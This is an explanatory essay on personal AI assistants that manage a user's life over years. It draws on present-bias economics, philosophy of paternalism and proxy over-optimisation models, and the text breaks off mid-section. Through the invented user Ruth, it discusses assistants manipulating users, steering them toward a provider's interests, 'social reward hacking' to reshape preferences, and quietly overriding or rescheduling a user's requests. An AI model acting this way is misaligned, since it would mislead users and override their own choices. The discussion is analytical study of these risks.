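# Personal AI assistants that manage a life over years: long-term goals, over-optimisation and who holds control

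## What lifelong personal assistants are and what they decide

A personal AI assistant is a software agent that keeps a memory of one person and acts for that person across apps and accounts, often without waiting for a request. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, it can read its user's mail, monitor a bill, reschedule a dinner, fill in a form and make a payment for as long as the user keeps the account. Large technology companies released such assistants to the general public in 2026. Someone who signs up at thirty could in principle still have the same assistant at sixty, with thirty years of notes on their habits, money and friends.

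An assistant that looks after a user's calendar, budget and friendships for ten years has to work from some picture of what the user wants out of life, whereas software that books one flight needs only a destination and a date. People often plan to do one thing and then want another when the time comes. The *provider* is the company that runs the assistant and sets its model and instructions. The *controller* is anyone able to change what the assistant does or sees. This is normally the provider, but it could also be a government, an insider or an intruder.

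### The products in December 2026

Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, on 8 September 2026 for adults in the United States. The company promised help with schedules, shopping and turning "long-term goals into action plans" (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). Users write to Muse in its own app or in WhatsApp. The advertised tasks range from sending an email or booking a trip to drawing up a yearlong exercise plan or setting up a business. Meta says the user shares a goal, Muse helps make a plan that fits the user's time and resources, and Muse then "advances the work on its own".

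Muse also keeps working after the user closes the app and makes unprompted suggestions, according to *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026). One sample message in Meta's launch graphic reads "Halloween is coming up. Want me to order costumes?" Muse has a free tier and paid plans at $20 and $100 a month. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in the first month and a half, according to *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, 2026). Meta launched Muse in Britain in late November, according to *Meta expands Muse to the U.K* (Hutchinson, 2026), and *Meet Muse* (Meta, 2026) announced the launch in the European Union on 7 December.

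OpenAI introduced AI assistants called "dots" on 29 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), a user sets up a dot by giving it a goal, connecting the apps it needs and defining what it may do on its own. At first only adults on two of the more expensive plans could have one, and the personal version was unavailable in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus three neighbours). On 28 October OpenAI began letting some American subscribers exchange text messages with their dot, which can also text first. On 2 December it extended dots to the $20-a-month plan worldwide, including Europe.

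In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI says that dots learn what matters to the user and "find ways to help before you ask". Its household examples are modest. A dot notices an unexpected rise in the internet bill and looks for a better deal. It sees that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. It also watches apartment listings or rearranges shifts at a volunteer event.

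Google began rolling out its agent, Gemini Spark, earlier. Gangwar (2026), in *Gemini Spark can now do more things for you and is faster*, wrote in mid-July that the rollout had started a few months before. People use Spark to automate tasks, build spreadsheets and delegate longer jobs. From 24 July Google offered it to AI Pro subscribers in the US and to subscribers on the more expensive AI Ultra plan elsewhere, though Sharma (2026), in *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access*, listed the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Nigeria as exceptions. By early August Spark was available in 160 countries, and Belfiore (2026), in *Gemini Spark*, described it as an agent that carries out chains of tasks using the user's own accounts and passwords.

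Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, came last of the four, announcing Claude Duet on 21 October 2026 with a waiting list for American subscribers (Bonifacic, 2026, *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots*). It still labels Duet a research preview. Duet is the most focused on work of the four assistants. It sends a briefing each morning, drafts next steps and works while the user is away. The sample conversation on the product page, Anthropic's *Claude Duet*, is with someone who runs cafés, and most of it concerns permits, investors and wrong deliveries.

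Two free programs do similar work with no provider running the service. The programmer Peter Steinberger first released OpenClaw, under another name, in November 2025, and the AI company Nous Research followed with Hermes Agent in early 2026. Both are self-hosted, meaning the user installs the software on their own machine, keeps its memory there and chooses which language model it calls. Anyone with the technical skill can run them, and people usually use them through a chat app to handle mail, calendars and errands. The user writes the instructions that a provider would otherwise write, although the model may still come from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

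Most of these advertised tasks have something in common: hardly anyone has mixed feelings about them. Nobody wants the higher internet bill. The yearlong exercise plan is different, because on many days of that year the user will not want to exercise, and Meta's promise about long-term goals covers a great many things of that kind. (Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had gone further in an August essay, which imagined agents working round the clock on their users' relationships, health and careers.)

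### How such an assistant works

All these products combine the same five parts, and the internet bill is a convenient task to follow through them.

A personal assistant is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to produce more text. In an agent, some of that text is commands to open a message, search a site or fill in a field. Ordinary software carries out each command and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next command. To deal with an internet bill, the model might open the company's email, compare the amount with last month's, search for rival offers and write a summary. This repeats until the task is finished or a step needs the user.

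The second part is the stored memory. A language model does not normally change between conversations, so the software around it keeps notes about the user and gives the model the relevant ones each time. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, these notes can draw on past chats, a list of saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, but memory does not retain every detail. The saved list alone worked badly because its entries became wrong or irrelevant over time, according to OpenAI's account of a method it calls "dreaming". Since April 2025, a background process has used many conversations to write a fresh summary of the user.

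Under that design, the assistant relies on a summary written by an automatic process that chose what to keep. Users can delete or correct outdated entries. But *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (Axios, 2026) points out that the control OpenAI added in 2026 to explain personalised answers shows only some of the context behind them, which makes it hard for users to correct the notes it leaves out. If an assistant still acts decades later on what someone cared about at thirty, the result is a form of *lock-in*, a state that is hard to leave. The term also describes dependence on a provider, when a user who moved to a rival would leave years of memory behind.

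The third part is the connections to a user's accounts, which determine how much of the user's life the software can reach. Anthropic advertises more than 6,000 connectors and plugins for Duet, including Gmail, Google Calendar and the payment company Stripe. ChatGPT can read a user's bank accounts, credit score, health records, mail and calendar if the user links them. With permission, a dot can also fill in saved passwords (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*).

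Permission rules come fourth. They sort actions into those the assistant may take alone and those the user must approve. A dot may check apartment listings all day, but its user approves every purchase. Muse handles low-risk tasks alone and stops before consequential ones. In Anthropic's demonstration, Duet fills in a county health-permit form, then shows the $640 fee with buttons to approve it or choose "Not now". The request expires in eight minutes.

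The last part is a background process that starts work unprompted. Without it, the other four would be a well-informed chatbot. The process can run on a timer or react to an event. In OpenAI's software, for example, a change in a connected app can start a task, such as when new information arrives in a channel the user wants monitored. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud, so it can work while the user's phone is off. When the process runs, the model receives the new event along with the stored goals and notes, then acts, messages the user or does nothing. Anthropic says that Duet "goes quiet until something needs you". In practice, the model decides what needs the user, based on the provider's instructions and the stored notes. A dot's profile lists what it is working on, what it is monitoring and what it has finished, but Keverenge does not mention a list of things it considered and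 passed over.

### One evening

Ruth, an invented user, is 32 and rents a flat. In January she told her assistant that her goals were to save for a home, keep up her friendships and stay healthy. The assistant turned these into a plan with a $700 transfer to savings each payday, a swim after work every Thursday and dinner with her old friend Tom after every other swim. At half past five on a wet Thursday in November, after a bad day at work, Ruth writes that she wants to order a $400 coat, cancel on Tom and skip the swim.

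The assistant could simply spend the money, send Tom an apology and clear the calendar. That would respect what Ruth has just said, but it would set each of her three goals back a little.

The assistant could first remind Ruth, for example, that the coat would reduce this month's transfer and that she cancelled on Tom last time too. Both statements are true, and she might be glad of them. But the assistant chose those two facts from hundreds, and a third, that she has swum every week since August, would have supported the opposite choice.

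Refusing to pay for the coat is harder to defend unless Ruth set such a rule herself. She can buy it on her phone in a minute, so a refusal is a minor inconvenience and may make her trust the product less.

Rescheduling looks gentler. The assistant might leave the coat in the basket until Saturday, move the swim to Sunday and offer Tom the following Tuesday. Ruth can overrule these changes, but she now has to make an effort to get what she asked for, rather than to stick to her plan. Tom is also affected, and nobody has consulted him.

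The assistant could also say nothing about the goals. That is as much a choice as the others, and it comes up far more often, because a background process can act before Ruth writes anything. The assistant could have messaged her at five o'clock, when the rain started, to say that the pool was nearly empty.

No single answer fits all three requests. Ruth can return a coat. Missing one swim is trivial, but missing forty is not. Tom may not mind one cancelled dinner but may stop inviting her after the fifth. Over ten years, or about 3,650 evenings, a slight bias in the assistant's decisions could make a real difference to her savings, health and friendships, even if it is too small for her to notice on any one evening.

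Three terms describe what is in conflict. A *momentary want* is what a person wants when choosing, such as the coat or the sofa. A *stated goal* is what the person has told the assistant to pursue, such as $700 a month. A *reflective goal* is an aim the person endorses on calm consideration. People often depart from their plans because of *present bias*, the tendency to give costs and rewards more weight when they are immediate than when planning ahead. If present bias explains Ruth's message, her stated goals are the better guide to what she would endorse on Sunday morning.

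Ruth's message may have another explanation. She could be coming down with flu, or she could have realised some time ago that she no longer enjoys Tom's company. Perhaps she took the $700 figure from an article on New Year's Day and it was always too high. In each case, her momentary want is closer to her reflective goal than her stated goal is, but she types the same message. The assistant has a record of what Ruth says and does, but it can only infer her reflective goals. This gets harder over many years because the assistant's reminders may change what she cares about. When an assistant's actions change what a person wants, this is called *preference influence*.

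Current permission rules do not settle any of this. A rule that Ruth must approve every purchase protects her only from buying things she does not want. This evening she wants the coat, so she would approve it.

### What could go wrong, and why the evidence is indirect

*Over-optimisation* means pursuing a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what matters to a person, past the point where further gains make that person worse off. For example, Ruth's savings keep growing because her assistant has talked her out of every holiday with friends. *Manipulation* is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it, such as getting Ruth to the pool by playing on her fear of the illness that killed her father. *Steering* means tilting advice and actions towards the controller's own interests or those of a paying third party. Hidden power is the controller's ability to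 do this when Ruth sees one reasonable-looking suggestion at a time and has nothing to compare it with.

Nobody has yet observed these assistants over a lifetime, or even over the time it takes to save for a home. In early December 2026, Muse was three months old, dots a little over two months and Duet about six weeks. Even the companies are still finding out what people do with these products. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that the launch of dots was limited partly because they need a lot of computing power and partly to help OpenAI and its users learn how people use them.

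Waiting for long-term evidence will help less than one might hope. A ten-year trial would have to follow a product that keeps changing. Between 22 September and 26 October 2026 alone, OpenAI put four new models into ChatGPT's work and coding modes. People who sign up for an assistant also differ from people who do not, so comparing their savings or friendships ten years later would partly measure those differences. For an individual user such as Ruth, we also can't observe how her life would have gone without an assistant.

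Judgements about lifelong effects have to rest on several partial kinds of evidence. Philosophical argument can clarify when it would be right to hold someone to a plan, but cannot establish how often an assistant would judge the case correctly. Mathematical models can show exactly how a proxy diverges from what it stands for, under assumptions that a real person may not satisfy. Researchers can put an AI model through a staged version of Ruth's evening thousands of times, usually without a real person taking part. Trials with people measure real choices, but mostly over short periods and often with simpler software than the assistants now on sale. Market studies and audits can reveal what a controller has the means and motive to do, which does not show that it has done it. Laws and technical designs set out what should happen. Records of use come closest to the products themselves, but they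 cover only months and over-represent failures bad enough for somebody to report.

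## Philosophical arguments: when may an assistant put long-term goals first?

Ruth plans on Sunday to swim on Thursday, but when Thursday comes she does not want to. Whether her assistant may hold her to the plan depends partly on why she changed her mind. One common reason is present bias, and economists have a simple model of it that makes the philosophical dispute easier to state.

### The arithmetic of present bias

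Standard economic theory assumes that people discount the future at a steady rate, so that each extra day of waiting takes the same proportion off the value of a reward. A person like that never drops a plan merely because the day has arrived. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, modelled a less steady person with two discount factors:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

U is the value of a course of action as the person sees it today. Today's enjoyment or discomfort is u₀, tomorrow's is u₁, and so on. δ (delta) is the ordinary discount factor, which applies once for every day of waiting. β (beta) applies once to everything that happens after today. If β is 1, it has no effect. If it is below 1, today gets extra weight over all later days. Each day gets this extra weight when it arrives, so the person's priorities change over time.

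Suppose a swim costs Ruth 10 units of effort on the day and brings her 12 units of health and good mood later, with β at 0.7 and δ at 1. On Sunday the effort and the benefit are both in the future, so she discounts both and values the swim at 0.7 × (12 − 10) = +1.4. On Thursday, the day of the swim, she discounts only the benefit and values it at 0.7 × 12 − 10 = −1.6. She therefore plans the swim, skips it, and plans it again for the following week, even though she learns nothing new between Sunday and Thursday and calculates correctly both times.

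Ruth plans any swim whose benefit exceeds the effort, but gets into the water only if 0.7 times the benefit exceeds the effort. When the effort is 10, she plans and then skips every swim with a benefit between 10 and about 14.3.

| Thursday | Effort | Later benefit | Value seen from Sunday | Value on the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 12 | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| Ruth has flu | 13 | 12 | −0.7 | −4.6 |
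| A friend is swimming too | 10 | 15 | +3.5 | +0.5 |

Ruth's cancellation on the Thursday she had flu was not a case of present bias, because she would never have planned that swim if she had known on Sunday that she would be ill. An assistant that treats every cancellation as a lapse will eventually press someone to exercise while ill.

Experiments collected in Laibson's 2018 lecture, *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, show this pattern. When people chose a snack for the following week, 74% took fruit over chocolate, but when they were about to eat it, 70% took chocolate. The size of the effect is less certain. One experiment with tedious work put β at 0.927, and at that value Ruth swims (0.927 × 12 − 10 = +1.1). Another, by Fedyk, put it at 0.82, at which the swim falls just short of being worthwhile. Fedyk's participants guessed that other people's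 β was 0.87 and their own was 1.03. They expected present bias in others but not in themselves, and someone who believes that has no reason to ask an assistant for restraint. Ericson and Laibson add that people can strongly prefer the present without being inconsistent or wanting commitment.

Laibson's 1997 paper treats a person as a series of selves, each in charge for one period and playing a game against the next. The formula shows exactly how Sunday's Ruth and Thursday's Ruth disagree. The 2018 lecture calls the planned level of effort "optimal". This is a judgement about which self to side with, and it does not follow from any values of β and δ.

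### What should the assistant serve?

An assistant could serve Ruth's present instructions, the goals she endorses on reflection, or her welfare as somebody else judges it. Philosophers developed arguments for each long before anyone built such software.

The case for obeying Ruth's latest instruction goes back to John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that a person's own good is never sufficient reason to compel a competent adult. He reasoned that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than outsiders do and have the most at stake, so outsiders who interfere will usually do it wrongly and in the wrong place. Mill allowed for emergencies. If a man is about to step on to a bridge you know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, you may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, you should warn him and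 let him cross, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think. By this standard, the assistant may tell Ruth that she cancelled on Tom last time too, but it must then send the apology.

Mill's argument that people know their own interests best is weaker against an assistant than against a Victorian magistrate. Software with ten years of Ruth's bank statements might predict her regrets better than she can. But Mill also argued that people develop judgement only by making choices, and better prediction doesn't answer that argument. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) raises a related worry about assistants that anticipate, or "intercept", what their users would have started themselves. If the assistant declines an invitation for Ruth before she has considered it, she never finds out whether she wanted to go.

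An assistant that promptly obeys Ruth lets her present self make every decision, while her later selves live with the consequences. It may also make present bias worse. Laibson's golden eggs are assets such as houses and pensions, which pay well over time but very badly if the owner tries to cash them in at once. This protects people from their own impulses, and Laibson suggested that financial innovation had weakened that protection by making money easier to reach. An assistant could likewise make it easier to act on impulse in the rest of life. To cancel on Tom, Ruth used to have to ring him and hear that he was disappointed, but an assistant could do it for her. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) warns that an assistant which learns only from what people do may satisfy short-term wishes at the expense of long-term well-being, especially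 if its developer profits from short-term gratification.

Serving reflective goals seems like a way to correct this without replacing Ruth's judgement with someone else's. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, or desires about what to desire. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that craving. Someone who hides the drug is serving the addict's second-order desire. Likewise, if Ruth sits on the sofa wishing she felt like swimming, a little encouragement supports something she already wants.

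Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein turned this idea into a policy programme in *Nudge* (2008). A cafeteria has to put some dish at eye level, just as an assistant has to mention some fact first. Since no arrangement is neutral, Thaler and Sunstein would pick the one that leaves people better off by their own judgment, while keeping every other option open and easy to take. The five o'clock message about the empty pool fits that description, but moving the swim to Sunday does so only if Ruth can move it back with a tap.

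The economist Robert Sugden replies that the planning self has no automatic authority. Someone who resolves to give up cake and then eats a slice may have nothing to regret, because people change their minds and may value being free to do so. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) imagined a "SuperReasoner" with perfect intelligence, memory and willpower who visits Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria. Flawless reasoning does not tell SuperReasoner whether to want cake or fruit, and whichever is at the front may still look nicer. So an assistant that could remove all of Ruth's errors might not find a set of true preferences underneath. Gary Watson pointed out a similar gap in Frankfurt's version in 1975. A desire about desires is still a desire, and there must be some further reason to rank it above the others. For example, an advertisement may have made Ruth wish she loved swimming.

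Sugden's reply defeats the rule that the earlier plan wins. It is a weaker objection to the idea of a reflective goal, which depends on calm endorsement rather than on coming first. An assistant can have evidence of endorsement, as when Ruth regrets the missed swim on Friday, says so in good moods and bad, and sets her own reminders. Inference from her behaviour alone is a poor substitute. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, note that stating preferences explicitly prompts a person to reflect, while passive inference does not. They do not claim that a model tailored to a user produces what that user would endorse on reflection.

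Even Ruth's calmest judgement can be wrong, which is the best argument for looking to her welfare instead. Suppose a controlling partner has persuaded her that she is better off without friends. Every Sunday she would sincerely confirm that she wants the assistant to turn Tom down. Objective-list theories of well-being can explain what has gone wrong, because they hold that some things, such as close relationships, are good for people whether or not they want them. Gabriel and colleagues mention another weakness of theories based on desire, which is that some of the best things in a life come as surprises that the person could not have wanted in advance.

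Acting on such a judgement against Ruth's wishes is paternalism. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, whose definition most later writers start from, says that one party acts paternalistically by interfering with another's liberty or autonomy, without consent, in the belief that this will make the other better off. Moving the swim in the hope that Ruth will not notice is paternalistic, and so is refusing to pay for the coat, unless she set that rule herself. An honest reminder is not paternalistic, although carefully selecting which true facts to tell her can come close. In "Paternalism" (1972), Dworkin argued that rational people would agree in advance to some interference, as a sort of insurance against their own foreseeable failings. But he held that whoever interferes must prove the need for it and use the least restrictive means.

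The strongest objection is about who writes the objective list. For a commercial assistant, that would be a company that has its own interests and has never met Ruth. There is a partial defence of such companies in Laibson's lecture. Universities give surprise tests, employers fix working hours and lenders require monthly repayments. Laibson calls this private paternalism and observes that hardly anyone advertises it. An employee can change jobs every few years but can't renegotiate the starting time every morning, which suits people who give in to temptation in the moment but choose sensibly at longer intervals. In Laibson's model, this benefits people if newcomers choose a firm by how content its existing workers or customers are. If they rely on their own forecasts and overestimate their willpower, firms exploit them, as gyms do when they sell annual memberships to people who will seldom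 come. Laibson also concedes that the benign version fails for savings and health, two of the three goals Ruth gave her assistant, because the results arrive too late for anyone to learn from them.

A provider therefore has a weak claim to overrule Ruth uninvited, even when it is right about her. Its claim would be much stronger if she had asked it to step in.

### When June overrules January

In January Ruth tells her assistant to refuse any withdrawal from her house fund before December, whatever she says later. In June she asks it to withdraw $3,000.

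The political theorist Jon Elster used Homer's story to analyse this kind of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens but knows that their song will make him steer on to the rocks, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore his orders until the ship is past. This kind of arrangement is often called a Ulysses contract. Refusing Ruth in June still overrides a sober adult who is asking for her own money, although her consent in January seems to answer the complaint against paternalism.

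Ulysses had an unusually easy case. He knew what would disturb his judgement and roughly how long it would last, and nothing in the song could give him a good reason to hit the rocks. Whether Ruth's request is similar depends on why she is making it. If she wants a holiday after a horrible week at work, she foresaw exactly this in January, and the assistant has good grounds to refuse. If her mother has fallen ill abroad, she never considered the possibility, and refusing would follow the wording of her instruction but defeat its purpose. The case is hardest if, after months of thought, she no longer wants to own a home.

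Ruth's assistant is in much the same position as the wife in an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will one day inherit great estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of the man who asks as a corrupted later self. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. Parfit suggests that the wife may feel that only the young man could release her from the promise, and that he no longer exists.

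Yet Parfit's theory also gives June a strong case. Parfit thought that what matters in a person's survival is psychological connection, meaning shared memories, intentions and character, which comes in degrees and usually weakens over the years. As it weakens, a later self becomes more like another person, and Parfit concluded that we ought not to do to our future selves what it would be wrong to do to other people. One adult may not lock up another's savings for her own good, so on this view it may also be wrong to do so to a distant later self. The argument has little force between January and June but a great deal between the ages of thirty and sixty. Mill had argued similarly in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) that the usual reasons for trusting people about their own interests assume that they judge from present experience, and that those reasons fail when someone tries to decide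 irrevocably what will suit them at a distant time.

A waiting period resolves much of this, because the assistant no longer has to work out whether Ruth is acting on impulse or has changed her goals. Suppose the holiday would give her 10 units of pleasure now and take away 12 later, and she weights anything in the future by 0.7. If she can have the money at once, the holiday is worth 10 − 0.7 × 12 = +1.6 to her, and she takes the money. If the money takes two weeks to arrive, the pleasure is also in the future, so the holiday is worth 0.7 × (10 − 12) = −1.4, and she leaves the fund alone. If she has really given up on buying a home, she will still want the money in two weeks. Laibson's 1997 model uses the same device, an asset whose owner must start the sale one period before the cash arrives.

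But waiting would not help Ruth's mother. If the assistant accepts Ruth's word that there is an emergency, she can claim one whenever she wants a holiday. If it demands proof, software decides whether her mother is ill enough. Ruth could let Tom release the money instead, but she would lose some privacy and might strain the friendship.

The law leaves people like Ruth a way out of such commitments. Laibson notes that a contract to force oneself to save tends to unravel because the later self can renegotiate it. American courts also generally won't enforce a penalty for breaking one, since they compensate losses and the other party has lost nothing. If the assistant wrongly refuses a request, Ruth can still log in to her bank, so the harm is limited. That is a good reason to permit such arrangements, but it would weaken if the assistant became the only practical route to her accounts. It would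 also weaken if the provider took a fee on her savings, because the provider, unlike Ulysses's crew, would then gain from holding her to her commitment.

### Experiences that change what a person values

So far Ruth has been able to imagine what she was choosing. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people cannot do this for some of life's largest decisions. Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way, as a first taste of durian does. Some of these also change what the person cares about. Paul's main example is having a first child.

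Under standard decision theory, people should estimate how good each outcome would be for them, weight it by its probability and pick the option with the highest total. Paul argues that Ruth can't do this for motherhood, because she doesn't know what it would be like for her and may come to judge it by values she doesn't yet hold. Paul compares this to an offer to become a vampire. All your friends have accepted, and they say it is wonderful and they would never go back, but they now judge it by the values of vampires.

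A better memory would not help the assistant here, because its ten years of notes describe a woman without a child. The provider might have records that Ruth lacks, showing how satisfied thousands of similar women were after having a child. Some of Paul's critics think that this kind of evidence is enough for a rational choice. Paul answers that a person who lets the averages decide has stopped living by her own judgement. She thinks Ruth should instead ask whether she wants to discover who she would become, which the assistant cannot learn from her calendar or bank statements.

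Paul's argument may be too strong, since moving city or changing career also changes people, and most of them manage to choose with partial information. But even a weaker version is a problem for anyone who builds a life planner, because an assistant that works steadily towards the goals Ruth set at 32 will treat anything that might change those goals as a risk to the plan. A baby would wreck the savings schedule, and a job in Lisbon would end the dinners with Tom. Years of small suggestions could steer her away from both. She would be locked in to an outdated picture of herself, yet content, and would still endorse her old goals because nothing had happened to change them.

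The provider also cannot rely on her thanking it later. Dworkin's 1972 essay suggested that parents may restrain a child partly because the child will come to see the point. That justification is weaker if the restraint itself produces the approval. In *The ethics of advanced AI assistants*, a summary of the longer report of the same name, Gabriel and Manzini (2024) expect that assistants could influence which goals people pursue and how they develop. The full report adds that it may become hard to tell whether an assistant has improved its user's life or the user has adapted to the assistant. Formal models of changing preferences have the same problem. For a decision this large, it is more defensible for the assistant to set out what it can, including the averages, and stop nudging.

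### Who may define a good life

Recent writing on AI assistants draws on all these arguments, and its main disagreement is about authority.

Gabriel and colleagues describe alignment as a relationship between the assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense. For example, a developer might manipulate users for its own purposes, or society might unduly limit a user's freedom for a collective goal. They would judge what counts as disproportionate using principles reached through fair public deliberation. They expect that without such a process, users will keep asking developers, "Who gave you the right to decide?"

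The report says assistants should not harm well-being, but takes no position on whether they should raise it above some baseline. It calls the balance between short-term wishes and long-term well-being one of the most important open questions in the field. One of its practical suggestions is that an assistant should offer several plans with different trade-offs and let the user choose. Ruth might see one plan for that Thursday that keeps the dinner and drops the swim, and another that puts off the coat until payday. This is better than a single recommendation, though the assistant still decides which plans she sees. Public deliberation can produce general rules, such as a ban on exploiting a user's fears, but it can't determine whether Ruth needs the swim more than she needs a night on the sofa.

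In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) ask whether an AI system should satisfy people's immediate preferences or challenge them for the sake of long-term benefit. They also ask how people can make their own choices while a system keeps reshaping their preferences. They draw on a psychological theory that everyone needs competence, autonomy and relatedness (a sense of connection to others). An assistant might therefore deliberately make some kinds of help less convenient so that its user doesn't lose skills. They allow it to argue for long-term growth with evidence and sound reasons, but only "if this is sought by the user".

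That condition is less reliable than it sounds because of what the paper calls "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social and emotional cues to shape a user's preferences and so gain short-term rewards such as longer conversations or higher ratings. Someone who has grown dependent on an assistant in this way may sincerely seek more of its guidance. Their request is evidence of consent, but the assistant may have helped to produce it.

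*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious proposal, that AI systems should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. It separates "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to bring their actions into line with their higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which others define or enforce those goals. Consented guidance roughly combines Frankfurt's second-order desire with Ulysses's instruction to the crew. The paper also argues against any central definition of flourishing, because knowledge of what makes a life good is local and scattered, and an attempt to settle it centrally "inevitably collapses into paternalism or authoritarianism". It favours a market in value settings, where a parent could buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity and communities could adapt or abandon a set of norms.

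Some of Laukkonen and colleagues' technical suggestions fit poorly with this. They propose training models to resist, when needed, short-term preferences that conflict with a user's stated long-term goals, and building memory systems that prioritise reflective values over impulsive requests. Somebody has to decide what counts as impulsive before any user has agreed to anything. They also suggest treating a user's shift from impulsive to reflective desires as a marker of future flourishing. If developers rewarded an assistant for that shift, it could earn the reward by changing what Ruth wants. Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that they leave open when an AI may resist a user's wishes and who has the standing to define flourishing.

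These positions do differ, but less than their slogans suggest. Gabriel and colleagues also warn against imposing one universal idea of well-being, and *Positive Alignment* would let governments define broad flourishing outcomes for private regulators to enforce. The groups also overlap: Gabriel worked on both the 2024 report and the 2025 paper, and several contributors to the 2024 report signed *Positive Alignment*, whose authors include employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Much of the argument over whether providers may define a good life is therefore among people who work for providers, and the laboratories' written rules for their models already contain some answers.

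Of the three proposals, consented guidance best answers Mill and Sugden, because the authority comes from the user, who can withdraw it. Its weakness is that people who see no present bias in themselves, like Fedyk's participants with their self-estimated β of 1.03, will not sign up for restraint. In a market of value settings, they will probably choose the most obliging assistant, and they may be the users whom present bias harms most. Without their consent, an assistant can still follow Mill's example of the risky bridge by warning them truthfully and then carrying out their instruction.

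## Mathematical models: how optimising a life can go wrong

Ruth's consent does not protect her from a badly chosen target. She may sincerely ask her assistant to help her save, and end up worse off because it does. Researchers have built several small mathematical models of how this can happen, which also show the drawbacks of each proposed remedy.

### Ten hours between savings and friends

Suppose Ruth has ten free hours a week. She spends s of them on saving money, by working overtime, cooking at home and hunting for cheaper bills, and the remaining f with friends. Her true welfare is

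welfare = ln(s) + ln(f), where s + f = 10

The natural logarithm, ln, rises steeply at first and then flattens, so the first hour with friends is worth far more to her than the eighth. Her assistant pursues only s.

| Hours on saving (s) | Hours with friends (f) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

Ruth was neglecting her savings, so at first she is better off when the assistant moves her from two hours to five. At eight hours she is only as well off as she was at two, and beyond that every increase leaves her worse off, although her savings keep growing. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a reliable guide once somebody aims at it.

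Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out how general the problem is in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world, and a machine maximises a target that includes only some of them. More of any feature is better for the person, and more of any included feature raises the target. Because resources are limited, increasing one feature can mean having less of another.

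The first result is that the machine can settle into a final state only when every omitted feature is at its lowest possible level. If one of them, such as friendship, were still above its minimum, the machine could take a little more from friendship and give it to savings. That would raise the target, so the state would not be final.

The minimum might be tolerable, so this alone doesn't prove that Ruth suffers. A second theorem shows that she must if two conditions hold. The first is that large enough changes in any direction are either impossible or do more harm than good. (Formally, for any level of welfare, the set of achievable states at least that good is closed and bounded.) The second is that an omitted feature can fall low enough. Optimisation will then eventually push the person below any given level of welfare, however low, whichever features the target includes and however the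 machine pursues them. Ruth's case meets both conditions if we define the features as ln(s) and ln(f), since ln(f) falls without limit as her hours with friends approach zero.

Two simple changes to the example would stop the theorem from applying. If Tom turns up for two hours every Sunday whatever the assistant does, f can't go below 2 and Ruth ends up no worse off than she began. If an hour of saving were always worth as much as an hour with friends, welfare would be s + f, and every division of the week would give a welfare of 10. The guarantee therefore depends on diminishing returns and on how badly the neglected part of a life can go. Both conditions seem realistic for friendship, where a person who declines enough invitations stops getting them.

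A better proxy doesn't necessarily help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also modelled a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being but can include only two of them in the target. They tried every pair, and optimising each one eventually pushed total welfare below its starting level.

### Stopping in time

One remedy is to forbid the assistant to change anything its target leaves out, so that any gain in the target is a real gain. But all ten of Ruth's hours are in use. If the eight with her friends are off limits, s stays at 2, and the assistant can do little for her except perhaps lower her internet bill. It would also need a list of everything the target leaves out, which would be long and which nobody has written.

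Another remedy is to update the target often. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can keep gaining if, at each review, she resets the machine's target to whatever currently gives her the most value for the resources it uses. When Ruth saves for two hours, a little more saving is worth 0.5 per hour and a little more friendship only 0.125, so savings are the right target. At five hours both are worth 0.2, and she should stop the shift. If the assistant moves one hour a month from friendship to saving, she reaches the best point after three months, and a review then would let her stop in time. After six months she has lost the whole gain, and after seven she is worse off than when she began.

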